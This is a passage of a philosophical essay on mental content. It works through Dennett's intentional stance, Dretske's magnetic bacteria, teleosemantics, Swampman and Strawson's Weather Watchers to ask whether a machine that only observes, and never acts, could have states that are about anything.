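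This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a robot's states can't be its own just because someone built it for a purpose, but it doesn't show that our thoughts are derivative in the way a map is. A map gets its meaning from people who already have thoughts about the place. Our thoughts can't get their meaning from natural selection in that way because, as Dennett himself insists, natural selection represents nothing. Someone who believes in original intentionality can therefore accept the whole evolutionary story and say that aboutness begins with us, but they still have to explain why Jones's thought is about one animal and not the other.

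Dretske thought that learning might give the robot original intentionality after its makers had finished with it, because experience could give its states functions that no engineer had assigned. Fodor objected that nothing marks the point at which training ends and mistakes begin to count. Dennett added that if learning can give states a function, so can evolution. These are good objections to the idea that learning gives states a perfectly definite meaning, but not to the idea that it gives them some meaning. Dretske's proposal does not easily extend to a machine that learns only by watching, because he also held that we attribute beliefs to explain behaviour that a creature has learned, and a machine with no outputs has no such behaviour.

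### Three ways of predicting

If no deeper fact settles what a state means, we need another account of what it takes to have a belief. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) starts from three ways of predicting what a system will do.

From the physical stance, we predict what a system will do from the laws of physics and what we know about its materials, as a cook does when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the stove. From the design stance, we assume that the system will do what its makers designed it to do. Anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but the prediction fails if someone fills the clock with liquid helium. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act accordingly. For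 example, we predict that a chess computer won't take your knight if it "knows" that it would lose a rook by doing so.

Dennett claims that any system is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word" if the intentional stance reliably predicts much of its behaviour. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* presents the stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about a system's real nature. That reading fits some of Dennett's earlier writing better than it fits *True Believers*. In *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*, Stich reports that Dennett came to think it was a tactical error to call his view "instrumentalism", and said he had always been a realist of a sort.

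Dennett excludes objects such as a lectern from the definition, even though a lectern behaves exactly as it would if it believed that it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. We already know that the lectern will stay where it is, so attributing beliefs to it doesn't help us predict anything.

### Does it depend on who is looking?

Whether the intentional stance helps seems to depend on what else the observer knows. An engineer can predict a thermostat without attributing beliefs to it. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who can predict us in the same way, by calculating the path of every particle in our bodies. It would be odd if we had beliefs from our point of view but not from theirs. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, says that Dennett's account makes agency seem to depend largely on the observer.

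Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern, however good their physics is. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors and predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements, or somebody else could have placed it, with much the same effect on the market. The Martians miss the pattern if they don't see that all of these are ways of ordering the shares. How well the intentional stance works isn't up to us, even though we can choose whether to adopt it.

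Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, says more exactly that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description. For example, a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to describe dot by dot. But if the picture consists of regular stripes with a few stray dots, describing the stripes and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. This definition removes one worry about the intentional stance, that every believer would need another believer to interpret it, so a creature on a planet that nobody had ever observed could have beliefs.

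A laboratory experiment provides a case similar to Nozick's Martians. Beim Graben (2018), in *Contextual emergence of intentionality*, describes tiny nickel spheres that float on water and form "snakes" when physicists apply an alternating magnetic field. With a plastic bead for a head, a snake swims around, picks up loose spheres and gets faster as it grows. The physics is well understood, but one of the discoverers joked that the snake had a very bad temper and seemed to hunt. Beim Graben takes this to show that knowing the physics doesn't stop people from adopting the intentional stance. The example also shows that the temptation to adopt the stance is little evidence that the snake has beliefs. On Dennett's terms, it would have a belief only if calling it hungry predicted its movements better than saying that it swims around and picks up spheres.

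In one large concession, Dennett says that two conflicting theories of a person's mind could both describe real patterns, and that there need not be any further fact about which one describes the person's actual beliefs. In his example, Brown and Jones each have a theory of what their friend Ella believes and wants. The theories mostly agree, but they sometimes lead to different predictions, even about whether she will kill herself. Each theory is wrong now and then, and over the years they do equally well. Dennett says that choosing between them would be up to the observer.

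So Dennett's reply to the objection only partly succeeds. Whether Ella has beliefs doesn't depend on who is looking, but exactly which beliefs she has sometimes might. Searle would find that unacceptable. Dennett thinks radically different interpretations of a human being are hardly ever a practical problem. He borrows a comparison from John McCarthy: the longer a coded message is, the less likely two unrelated ways of decoding it will both make sense.

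List prefers to treat the success of the intentional stance as good evidence that a system is an agent, rather than as what makes it one. This sounds more like common sense, but it leaves open what makes a system an agent.

### A thermostat with more sensors and more to do

Dennett uses a thermostat to explain how a state's content could become more definite. He first credits it with about six beliefs, for example that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but then withdraws them because it has no concept of a room or a boiler. With different connections, the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. We can say at most that it believes something is too much one way or the other.

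Dennett then gives the thermostat an eye that can spot people shivering, an ear so that people can tell it they are cold, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses the fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that the device could do without internal changes. Eventually only one interpretation is left, for practical purposes, and Dennett says that the device now has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in. Human beings are further along the same scale. A simple thermostat would work on many kinds of alien planets, but a person would notice the difference on any planet that wasn't almost an exact copy of Earth.

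Even then, the device might have a twin on Twin Earth, connected to a twin boiler. Dennett says that the device's beliefs are about the boiler it is actually connected to, and that human beliefs are likewise about the things people are actually connected to.

Dennett adds the sensors and the jobs together, so he doesn't say how much the sensors alone would narrow the possible interpretations. They would probably narrow them a lot. The eye, the ear and the geography all concern what the device takes in, and each rules out some interpretations. McCarthy's comparison also supports this, because a coded message doesn't have to do anything to become easier to decode. A year of video from a camera in Winnipeg would fit far fewer possible worlds than a year of readings from one thermometer.

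Dennett describes the fit between a device and its environment as a constraint that works in both directions. If someone changes the environment, the sensors put the device into a new state. If its state stays the same, it can work properly only in a very specific environment. A machine that only watches can clearly meet the first condition, but it is less clear what "working properly" means for such a machine. It might mean correctly predicting what its camera will show next. A machine that had learned to expect snow in December would then predict badly if someone moved its camera to Brazil.

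Schweizer, in *Conceptual Inversion and the Symbol Grounding Problem*, argues that sensors can never determine what a state is about. The same signals could come from a real room or a good enough simulation, and secretly replacing an object with an identical one wouldn't change them. That is true, but acting wouldn't solve the problem either. A good simulation would respond to the machine's movements, and an identical boiler would light when the thermostat switched it on. Schweizer agrees that adding bodily movement isn't enough. Like Dennett, he denies that people have original intentionality, but he thinks it is only a convention to say that a thermostat represents temperature, and that nobody could be wrong about it.

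A machine's actions can still help us decide what counts as an error. If someone breathes on a thermostat's sensor, the sensor correctly registers warm air, but the heating goes off in a cold room. The thermostat's job gives us a reason to call that a mistake about the room. A machine with no job might manage something similar if it combined readings from sensors at both ends of the room to estimate a single temperature. It could then discount the reading from the sensor that someone had breathed on.

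### Can the stance apply to something that does nothing?

The intentional stance applies easily to a computer that prints rain forecasts. We can say that it believes a front is coming and predict what it will print. So the stance needs behaviour to predict, but that behaviour doesn't have to affect what the system observes.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested a version of Dennett's criterion. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and how social science experiments would turn out. For each case, the researchers made 16 different requests, some for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then tried to explain all the answers to a case with a single number, which they interpreted as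 the model's degree of belief. For the most capable models, the number inferred from the probability answers predicted the decisions, and the reverse also held. These predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5. Weaker models did much worse.

None of these decisions affected a patient, so a system can do well on this test without acting on the things it gives answers about. But Smolin and Wilder chose the questions. Their results show that a model's answers fit together, but not whether the number is about kidneys or only about descriptions of kidneys. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) uses the same predictive definition of belief, but notes that a change of context easily alters what a language model seems to believe, and that models often treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

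A machine with no outputs is a harder case. From the outside, the unplugged seismometer computer is just like the lectern, since both just sit there, as we knew they would. In a note to *True Believers*, Dennett considers beings that have no use for communicating, predicting or observing, and says he can't see why we would call them intelligent. But the computer observes, and it may also predict.

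We can apply the stance by asking what the computer would do if someone plugged it back in. Dennett says that when we talk about beliefs we are indirectly measuring dispositions to behave, and a completely paralysed person presumably still has those. This approach works for a machine that has lost its screen, but it works less well for one that never had a screen, because what that machine would display depends on how an engineer connects one, and she would first have to decide what the machine's states mean.

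Another way is to count changes inside the machine as behaviour. Dennett has an example that suggests this, although he uses it for a different purpose. In the Game of Life, the cells of a grid turn on and off according to one simple rule, and in principle someone could arrange trillions of them into a computer that plays chess against itself. An observer who knew only the rule would have to calculate every cell to predict what the grid would look like later, but one who realised that it was playing chess could work out a good move instead. Nothing leaves the grid, so everything the observer predicts is a change inside it.

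Similarly, someone reading the seismometer computer's memory might predict its next contents by saying that the computer thinks there has been an earthquake in Chile and expects the slower waves to arrive soon. If this description is shorter than an account of the circuits, the pattern is real by Dennett's definition. Mathematical versions of the stance also interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs. But Dennett's rule is to attribute as beliefs only the truths relevant to a system's interests. The chess player wants to win, while it is harder to say what the seismometer computer wants. Perhaps wanting to predict its next input would be enough. If the machine is simple, someone who knows that it runs an earthquake-locating program might predict its states just as well, and talk of belief would then add nothing.

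Dennett's rule in Panama is less favourable to a machine like this. The franchise holder chose the two-bitser because state Q makes it accept the right coins. A seismologist might have chosen the computer to detect earthquakes before anyone unplugged it, and its states might still mean earthquakes for a while afterwards. But if a machine has never had any outputs, its states have never been useful to anyone, so nobody could have selected it for what its states detect. By this rule its states would mean nothing, even if they formed a pattern that we could describe as beliefs.

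## Magnetic bacteria in the wrong hemisphere: content that depends on use

The owners of Dennett's coin detector help determine what its states mean, but the bacteria that Fred Dretske discussed in 1986 have no designer or owner. They live in water and contain chains of tiny magnets called magnetosomes, which line them up with the Earth's magnetic field like compass needles. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes down towards magnetic north, so a bacterium that swims north along it heads for the mud, as Scientific American's *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* (1981) explains. This keeps the bacterium alive by taking it away from the surface water, which contains a lot of oxygen, a poison to it.

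A northern bacterium moved to the southern hemisphere still swims towards magnetic north. But the field there slopes up in that direction, so the bacterium swims up into water that kills it. A bar magnet could also draw it upwards in the northern hemisphere. Dretske was looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), he seemed to have found it.

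Whether the bacterium has made a mistake depends on what the position of its magnets represents. If it represents the direction of magnetic north, it is accurate in both hemispheres, even though following it kills the bacterium in the south. If it represents the direction of oxygen-poor water, it is accurate in the north and wrong in the south. Bacteria native to the southern hemisphere generally swim south, which also takes them down, so north seems to matter only as a way of getting away from oxygen. But the magnets perform their function by pointing north, and Dretske concluded that both descriptions of that function were reasonable, so he couldn't count the example as a clear case of error.

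### What a reliable sign leaves open

The bacteria are a problem for the simplest scientific account of aboutness, on which a state represents whatever it reliably indicates. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, illustrates indication with a thermometer. The alcohol column's height of 3.5 centimetres carries the information that the temperature is 10°C because the height guarantees that temperature, or at least makes it probable. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske required a guarantee. On his account, a state carries the information that something is the case only if the probability that it is the case, given the state and certain background conditions, is exactly 1.

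According to *Dretske's Compass*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, Dretske thought that even a compass has a modest kind of original intentionality. A compass can indicate the direction of the magnetic pole without indicating the direction of a polar bear that happens to be standing there. So whether a compass indicates an object's direction depends on how we describe the object, which is one of the oddities Chisholm noticed in aboutness.

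Error is much harder to explain. Suppose the thermometer has a small hole and some of the alcohol leaks out. The column might then stand at 3.5 centimetres when the temperature is 12°C. The height therefore guarantees only that either the glass is intact and the temperature is 10°C, or there is a hole of a certain size and it is somewhat warmer, and so on for everything else that could affect the column. If the thermometer represents this whole list, it is never wrong. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the content becomes a series of alternatives joined by "or".

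Dropping the guarantee and saying that a state represents whatever it correlates best with would probably make its content too specific. A state that responds to tubas probably correlates best with tubas seen close up in good light, but seeing a tuba isn't seeing that the light is good. Counting only what happens in suitable conditions would require us to know what a state is about before we could choose the conditions, since, as Ryder points out, good light is suitable for recognising tubas but not stars.

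The magnets also raise the same problem as the camera whose state varies with both an animal and the light it reflects. In the bacterium's home waters, magnetic north and oxygen-poor water lie in the same direction, so the magnets' alignment correlates with both. Excluding the cases where the magnets mislead the bacterium wouldn't settle which of the two they represent, because both are present when everything works properly.

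Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, discuss the finding that large neural networks trained on different data come to organise their inputs in similar ways. Some researchers infer that the networks are converging on a representation of reality. Landau and Keren reply that the similarity doesn't settle what any of the internal states represent, or which of them would count as errors. They also cite a mathematical result that bigger networks offer more opportunities for accidental matches. When the researchers who proved it corrected for these matches, much of the reported similarity disappeared, but some remained.

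Fodor's own solution still relies on causes. Dogs may produce a person's "dog" state, and so may foxes seen in poor light, but foxes do so only because dogs do. If dogs stopped producing it, foxes would stop too, but dogs could still produce it if foxes didn't. The state is therefore about dogs. This account doesn't require the person to act, so it would suit a machine that only watches. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* raises the serious problem that a well-placed electrode could produce the same brain state whether or not dogs ever did. It is also hard to say why the foxes' effect should depend on the dogs' effect in this way, unless the state already means "dog".

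### Dretske on learning and on movement

In 1981, Dretske tried to rule out the unwanted causes by appealing to how a creature learns. During a learning period, a teacher makes sure that only real dogs, clearly visible, produce a certain state in the learner. Afterward, the state means "dog", and if a fox produces it, the learner has made a mistake. The learner needs only to receive the right information, so one that only observes could qualify, such as a computer that gets its pictures from a fixed camera.

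Besides objecting that nothing marks the end of learning, Fodor asked in 1984 what would have happened if the fox had turned up a minute before the training ended. It would have produced the same state, so what the learner acquired fits "dog or fox" just as well as "dog". If the state stands for dogs because the teacher meant it to, then its meaning is borrowed from the teacher. In *Naturalizing Semantics*, Slater likewise concludes that Dretske's appeal to learning doesn't establish that misrepresentation is possible.

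Dretske's 1986 paper used learning differently. Giving the bacterium a second way of finding oxygen-poor water, such as a light sensor, wouldn't be enough, because its state might then mean "magnetic north or dim light". But if it could keep learning new signs of oxygen-poor water, there would be no fixed list of signs for its state to represent, and the water itself would be the better candidate. An observer also seems able to learn this way, since a creature can learn that two things go together without producing either of them. But requiring this kind of learning would mean that an animal couldn't misrepresent anything through senses that worked from birth, which is hard to believe. Dretske later seems to have dropped the requirement.

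In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske made movement central to his account of representation. Suppose a state in a rat's brain reliably occurs when the rat smells cat, but at first has no effect on what the rat does. After a narrow escape, the state starts to make the rat freeze. Learning has given the state control over this movement because the state indicates cats, and indicating cats is now its function. If a blanket that a cat once slept on makes the rat freeze, the state has misrepresented the situation.

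On this account, the fact that the state indicated cats helps to explain why the rat now freezes. By the same standard, the states of the unplugged seismometer computer have no content, since none of them has ever controlled a movement. Dretske required control of movement because he wanted to know how the content of a belief could explain what an animal does. Someone who asks only whether a state is about anything could replace movement with another effect, such as prediction. A state would then represent earthquakes if learning gave it a role in predicting the next signal because it indicated earthquakes. Dretske's example neither supports this proposal nor gives a reason to reject it.

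Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's attempt to explain representation in terms of correlation and function fails in a way that suggests a better theory. One reason to look for a different theory is that a signal can be very useful without being reliable.

### What the consumer needs

Papineau (2016) illustrates this in *Teleosemantics* with vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. When they hear the eagle call, they look up. Suppose clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the eagle calls. The monkeys may still be better off with such an oversensitive alarm, because looking up needlessly does little harm, while missing an eagle can be fatal. The call would then be a poor indicator of eagles, but it would still mean "eagle", since looking up helps the monkeys only when there is one.

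Ruth Millikan built a theory on this idea in the 1980s. In her theory, every representation has a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which uses it. These may be two animals, as with the monkeys, or two parts of the same animal. To work out what a representation means, we look at past occasions when the consumer's response helped its ancestors survive and reproduce, and ask what the representation had to correspond to for the response to help.

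The parts of the bacterium that make it swim use the magnets' pull, which makes them its consumer. They have kept bacteria alive by taking them away from oxygen. *Ruth Millikan's Biosemantics* (2007) quotes Millikan as saying that all they need is that "the pull be in the direction of oxygen-free water at the time". On this account the pull represents oxygen-free water, and a northern bacterium in the southern hemisphere misrepresents where that water is. Millikan also holds that the same retinal image can represent different things to different animals. A small, fast-moving image represents a bug to a toad, because the toad's reflex is for catching food, but a passing female to a male hoverfly.

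Paul Pietroski challenges this account with a thought experiment. The kimu are simple creatures, and predators called snorf hunt them in the valley at dawn. A mutation gives some kimu a state that responds to red things and makes the kimu approach them. These kimu climb the hill each morning to see the sunrise, so the snorf don't catch them, and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means that a place is free of snorf. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Papineau replies that we are imagining creatures with general-purpose eyesight. If the state never does anything but get the kimu away from snorf, it is less odd to say that it represents safety. This reply is fair, but it makes the kimu much less like anything we would ordinarily say can see.

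Karen Neander thought that what a sensory state represents depends on what the system producing it has the function of responding to. A frog's eyes respond to small, dark, moving things and can't detect whether something is nutritious, so the frog's state represents a small, dark, moving thing, not food. By similar reasoning, the bacterium's magnets respond to magnetic fields and can't detect oxygen, so moving the bacterium to the southern hemisphere wouldn't cause a misrepresentation. Neander's view requires less of an observer than Millikan's, because the content doesn't depend on what happens after the state occurs. But it still requires a history in which natural selection favoured the response, and in animals, selection favours a way of seeing only if it improves what they do.

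The bacterium may be too simple to represent anything. Artiga argues in *Strong Liberal Representationalism* that many simple detectors do represent, because treating them as representing helps to explain their behaviour and leaves room for error. But even if the bacterium represents nothing, Dretske's problem remains, because we would still need to know why a person looking across a room sees a chair and not a pattern of light.

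### Beliefs that make actions succeed

Suppose a representation *R* leads a consumer to do *B*, and the consumer's purpose is to achieve *E*. According to Papineau's general formula, *R* then represents the condition *C* that ensures that *B* will bring about *E*. For example, if someone wants food and a belief leads her to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge, because that is what would make the trip succeed.

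The formula needs a limit on what counts as the purpose. When a frog's tongue catches a fly, the fly fills its stomach, which feeds its blood and helps it reproduce, and the frog's brain state might be about any of these. Papineau answers that each part of an animal has a specific job. If a frog catches a fly but can't digest it, the fault lies with the stomach, not the system that caught the fly. He concludes that the state represents a flying insect.

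Success semantics, a related view dating back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1927, also says that a belief's truth condition is whatever would make the resulting actions satisfy the believer's desires. It doesn't require the desires to have biological functions. The view is difficult to apply because people rarely act on one belief at a time. A trip to the fridge, for example, depends on beliefs about where the fridge is and whether one can walk. Papineau proposes finding the conditions under which whole sets of beliefs lead to success, then comparing sets that share a belief to work out what that belief contributes. Even then, success depends on things like gravity that the person may have no beliefs about.

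Many beliefs never lead to any action. Papineau explains how these beliefs can have content by saying that we build new thoughts from concepts whose meaning comes from their role in other thoughts. He gives the example "old tables make good toothpicks", which probably nobody had thought before he wrote it down. A honeybee's dance can likewise direct other bees to a place that no earlier dance has indicated, because the system of dances as a whole has been useful. So a creature can think about things it will never act on, such as a distant star. But on this view it gets its basic concepts by acting, so a machine that has never acted would have no concepts from which to build thoughts.

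### A man made by lightning

Donald Davidson, who thought that a person's history helps to determine what his words mean, described a case in 1987 that is awkward for any theory of this kind. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical duplicate of Davidson. Swampman goes home, greets Davidson's friends and talks about philosophy, and nobody notices anything wrong. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so nothing in him has a function of the kind Millikan describes. Her theory therefore implies that he has no thoughts about anything.

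Millikan and Neander accept this conclusion and try to make it less strange. We used to count whales as fish, and a better theory corrected us. Neander adds that anything as intricate as an eye normally has a history of selection, so we naturally assume that Swampman's eyes are for seeing, and we make the same assumption about his thoughts. The comparison is less convincing for thoughts than for eyes, because if Swampman has conscious experiences, something may look red to him, and that sounds like a state with content. Dretske responded by denying that consciousness depends only on what is inside a person at the time. Neander and Papineau instead deny that a conscious experience must be about something.

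Papineau's main reply is that Swampman doesn't exist. He compares teleosemantics, the view that content depends on biological functions, to the discovery that water is H₂O. Chemists don't worry that we can imagine water made of something else, and Papineau says that all the creatures that actually represent things have a history of selection. He admits that if a Swampman did exist, teleosemantics "would simply be false". This admission is risky because it makes the theory depend on what happens to exist. Critics have replied that some real cases are somewhat like Swampman, and that even the possibility of a Swampman shows that representing isn't the same as having the right history.

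Other philosophers don't require a long history. Bence Nanay says that a part of an organism has a function if it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness, as Swampman's eyes would. According to Landau and Keren, Nicholas Shea thinks that Swampman has no settled content at first but acquires it as he deals with his surroundings and learns from success and failure. Landau and Keren think that artificial systems could acquire functions in a similar way, through learning or design. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* suggests that even people who think Swampman has thoughts from the start would attribute few or none to him if he appeared somewhere without oxygen, where chaotic light gave him no information about his environment.

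Unlike Swampman, most computers have a history. If an engineer copies a trained program onto a new machine, the copy has its structure because the original did, so it has a history even before it is switched on. The seismometer computer has a history too. If it lacks content, that is because nothing has ever used its states. The Swampman case doesn't help us assess that explanation, because Swampman can already use his states to walk, talk and open the fridge.

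### Does the consumer have to move anything?

On Papineau's account, a consumer's job can be to produce further representations. Some parts of the visual system detect edges, and others use the results to identify objects. The first parts represent edges because the others use their output in ways appropriate to edges. So a state doesn't have to control a muscle directly to represent something.

But the representation of an object also needs a consumer, and so does whatever that consumer produces. Papineau says that interpretation has to be "a matter of acting, not thinking further thoughts", because otherwise each state would get its meaning from another state that also needed interpreting. In an animal, this series ends when the animal moves. Anderson, in *Representation, evolution, and embodiment*, also ties content to the guidance of action, and Shea's theory requires a system to produce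 outcomes, by which he means movements, actions or their consequences.

In the seismometer computer, one part might detect the fast waves from an earthquake, a second might use them to estimate where the earthquake happened, and a third might predict when the slower waves will arrive. The computer then compares the prediction with the signal. Whether they match is a physical fact that nobody has to interpret, so the series ends there without the computer moving anything. If a training process had kept this arrangement because its predictions matched, the last part would have a function too. Papineau's argument therefore shows that the series must end in something other than another representation, but not that it must end in an action.

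It is less clear that the computer's states would be about earthquakes. Its predictions succeed whenever the next signal matches them, even if someone is feeding it a recording. Its success may therefore depend only on its input, whereas the bacterium needs water that is actually low in oxygen, because oxygen kills it whatever its magnets are doing.

A follower of Millikan could answer that we should ask why the predictions worked in the past. They worked because real earthquakes send out fast waves and then slow ones. On this view, the recording would fool the computer, just as the bar magnet fools the bacterium. This answer seems reasonable if the computer learned from real earthquakes, and it doesn't require the computer to have a body. It would not persuade someone who thinks that a mistake has to matter to the system that makes it.

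A creature might care about something without being able to do anything about it. Papineau says that a desire is for whatever effect its biological purpose is to produce. Critics have pointed out that people want sunny weather, although wanting it can't help bring it about. Papineau could reply that we build this desire from concepts we acquired by acting. That reply would not work for a creature that cared about the weather but had never been able to act.

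## Strawson's Weather Watchers, who perceive but cannot act

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the British philosopher Galen Strawson imagines creatures called Weather Watchers, which care about the weather but can't act. They live rooted to the ground, scattered over the surface of a planet. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires, and they think of the world as an objective place laid out in space. *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018) quotes Strawson's description of them as "constitutionally incapable of any sort of behavior". Their mental lives have no effects that anyone else could observe.

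Unlike paralysed people, the Weather Watchers have no dispositions to act. Milligan (2007) points out in *Whimsical Desires* that paralysed people still have these dispositions, which is part of what makes their situation frustrating.

Strawson argues against what he calls neobehaviourism, the assumption that beliefs and desires consist at least partly in dispositions to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes the most widely held theory of desire, on which wanting something is being disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. On this theory, someone can want a mango without looking for one, so long as she would get one if it were less trouble. Dennett ties belief to dispositions in a similar way. The Weather Watchers have beliefs and desires without any such dispositions, so if they are even possible, neobehaviourism is false.

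Putnam reviewed the book for the *London Review of Books*. He disagreed with much or all of it, but thought it a genuine contribution because it so clearly set out views he rejected.

### Hoping for rain

People want many things they know they can't affect, such as sunshine tomorrow or a win for their team. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, adds the case of a mother who wants her child to apologise without being prompted, so part of what she wants is to do nothing about it herself.

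One reply is that these are only wishes. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker similarly denied in 2017 that the Weather Watchers have desires. According to the blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 19*, they think that a person desires something only if she could do at least one thing that she doesn't consider useless for bringing it about. They conclude that she stops desiring it once she believes she has it. The post objects that if she then lost it and started trying again, her desire would have vanished and come back out of nowhere. It is more natural to say that she had the desire all along. Even so, according to the post, there is no reason to attribute desires to Weather Watchers, because we use desires to explain what people do. But that reason concerns the evidence available to us, and a Weather Watcher that longed for rain would have its own evidence.

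Milligan gives an example of a serious desire that no one can do anything about. A man's best friend has written a paper arguing that Torter, a strange substance on a distant planet, is H₂O. The man has no interest in Torter itself, but he cares about his friend, so he really wants Torter to be H₂O.

A defender of the action theory could say that a Weather Watcher has a disposition to act because it would act if it had limbs and believed it could make rain. According to Milligan, Strawson replies that the conditions that trigger a disposition can't include turning something into an agent. Milligan, for example, is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*. Without Strawson's rule, a heap of the chemicals in his body would have the same disposition, because it would applaud if someone first arranged it into a person like him.

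The comparison is a little unfair, since the heap has no mind and the Weather Watcher supposedly has one. But the defender also faces the same difficulty as with the seismometer computer that never had a screen. A Weather Watcher's behavior with limbs would depend on how someone connected them. Its longing for rain might make it wave at the clouds with one set of connections and curl up with another, so adding limbs wouldn't reveal a disposition that was already there.

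Roughley accepts Strawson's case against the action theory but not his alternative, on which wanting rain is closely linked to being disposed to feel pleased when it rains. He imagines "Disaffected Weather Watchers", which can neither act nor feel pleasure or displeasure. They still set standards for the weather and note whether it meets them, but they don't enjoy it when it does. Roughley thinks the core of wanting is an attitude one could express as "Let it be the case that it rains", since cleaners can want to empty a bin without expecting any pleasure from it.

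Roughley admits that we might not call this attitude wanting in the everyday sense. He also thinks the creature must keep the capacity for belief, because it can't set a standard for how things are to be without some idea of things being a certain way. Wanting therefore depends on believing, but arguably not the reverse. This matters for a machine that only watches, since it may have nothing like a desire. The examples about sunshine and football show that desire can exist without any useful action, but they don't show that belief can.

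### Is the story coherent?

Someone who thinks that beliefs are partly dispositions to behave can say that Strawson's description contradicts itself, because it gives the creatures beliefs and then takes away something that beliefs require. The description may sound coherent because we imagine what it would be like to be a Weather Watcher. We picture it seeing the sky darken, expecting rain, and being disappointed when the cloud passes over, and nothing seems to be missing. So the story is persuasive to the extent that having the right experiences seems to be enough for having beliefs, and it won't persuade a critic who denies that.

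We also learned about clouds and distances while able to move, so we may too easily grant the Weather Watchers an idea of objective space. Strawson stipulates that they have this idea, so he doesn't have to explain how they acquired it. That is fair in an argument about what beliefs are, but it means we can't use the story to determine whether a creature could learn about space without moving.

The Weather Watchers may still be mentally active. Milligan notes that by "action" Strawson means overt, public behaviour, not the kind of action involved in mental arithmetic. A Weather Watcher could presumably count clouds, shift its attention from one to another, or try to remember last winter. The story is therefore not an objection to the view that representing the world requires some kind of mental activity.

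In *'Mental'*, a chapter of the same book, Strawson says that he writes a sentence by waiting for the right words to come into his mind, through a process he knows nothing about. In a more extreme version of the Weather Watchers, all their forecasts would come to them this way, without effort or control. It is hard to see why those forecasts would no longer be about the weather.

In *Real Intentionality v.2*, Strawson also uses such creatures, which he calls both Weather Watchers and Pure Observers, to argue against theories that explain content by biological function. A Pure Observer's states have never helped it to survive and never could. Yet it could expect rain, see that none came and realise that it had been wrong, so it could misrepresent the world without any help from natural selection. Papineau could reply, as he did about Swampman, that no such creature exists and that his theory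 concerns only those that do. Strawson thinks this misunderstands the task, because an account of aboutness as a physical phenomenon should cover every physical thing that could have it, whether or not it evolved.

If neither behaviour nor function gives a Weather Watcher's thoughts their content, something else must make those thoughts about the cloud rather than, say, the light reaching its eyes.

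### Robots that collect purple pyramids

Strawson answers that the creature is conscious. In support, he asks whether the states of something without experience could be about anything, unless they got their aboutness from people. He imagines Luke, a robot without experience that engineers have built to travel round a room, pick out the purple pyramids from among other shapes and drop them in a box, which recharges the robot. Luke's states might get their aboutness from the engineers. But a second robot, Fluke, is physically identical to Luke and came into existence by cosmic accident. Fluke has no makers, yet it is tempting to say that some of its states are about purple pyramids.

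Strawson thinks that if we count Fluke's state as being about a pyramid because a pyramid caused it, we will find aboutness everywhere: "If any photo has it, so does any photon." Every effect carries information about its cause, as the flight of a football carries information about the kick. A puddle that reflects the moon seems special only because we imagine someone standing where they can see the reflection.

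Each state would also be about too many things. The pyramid reflects light into Fluke's camera, the camera sends a signal to Fluke's control system, and the signal produces the state. Since the state carries information about every step, it would be about all of them.

Strawson denies that Fluke's behaviour can narrow down what its states are about. Suppose engineers train such a robot in a simulator and then put it in a real room that matches the simulation exactly. In the simulator, its states weren't about real pyramids. He sees no reason why, after the move, they should be about pyramids any more than about the signals reaching its control system. A person secretly moved to a perfect simulator would be wrong about almost everything, but the robot can't be wrong about what its states are about in either place.

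This is less convincing than Strawson makes it sound. Fluke needs to recharge. In the simulator its signals would be the same, but its battery would go flat. So its success depends on there being real pyramids, just as the magnetic bacterium's survival depends on water that is actually low in oxygen. That seems a good reason to say the state is about the pyramid rather than the signal.

Strawson would answer that this standard would also make us count many states of embryos and single cells, and that we pick out robots and birds only because their behaviour interests us. But he admits that requiring a biological function would exclude "99.9 recurring per cent" of the candidates in the universe. A theory on which some cells represent a few things may be surprising, but it doesn't imply that everything represents everything, and Millikan could readily accept it.

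The reply about Fluke's battery isn't available for the seismometer computer, because the computer's predictions can succeed without a real earthquake. Strawson's objection that there are too many causes to choose from is therefore much harder to answer for a machine that only observes and has no experience, unless the machine's history can determine which cause it represents, as a follower of Millikan would say.

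Strawson concludes that either all intentionality involves experience, or Dennett is right and intentionality doesn't really exist, but is only a useful way of talking. Dennett wouldn't put it so bluntly, since he thinks beliefs are real patterns. Strawson rejects the second option because he is as certain that his conscious thoughts are about particular things as he is that he exists.

### What consciousness is supposed to add

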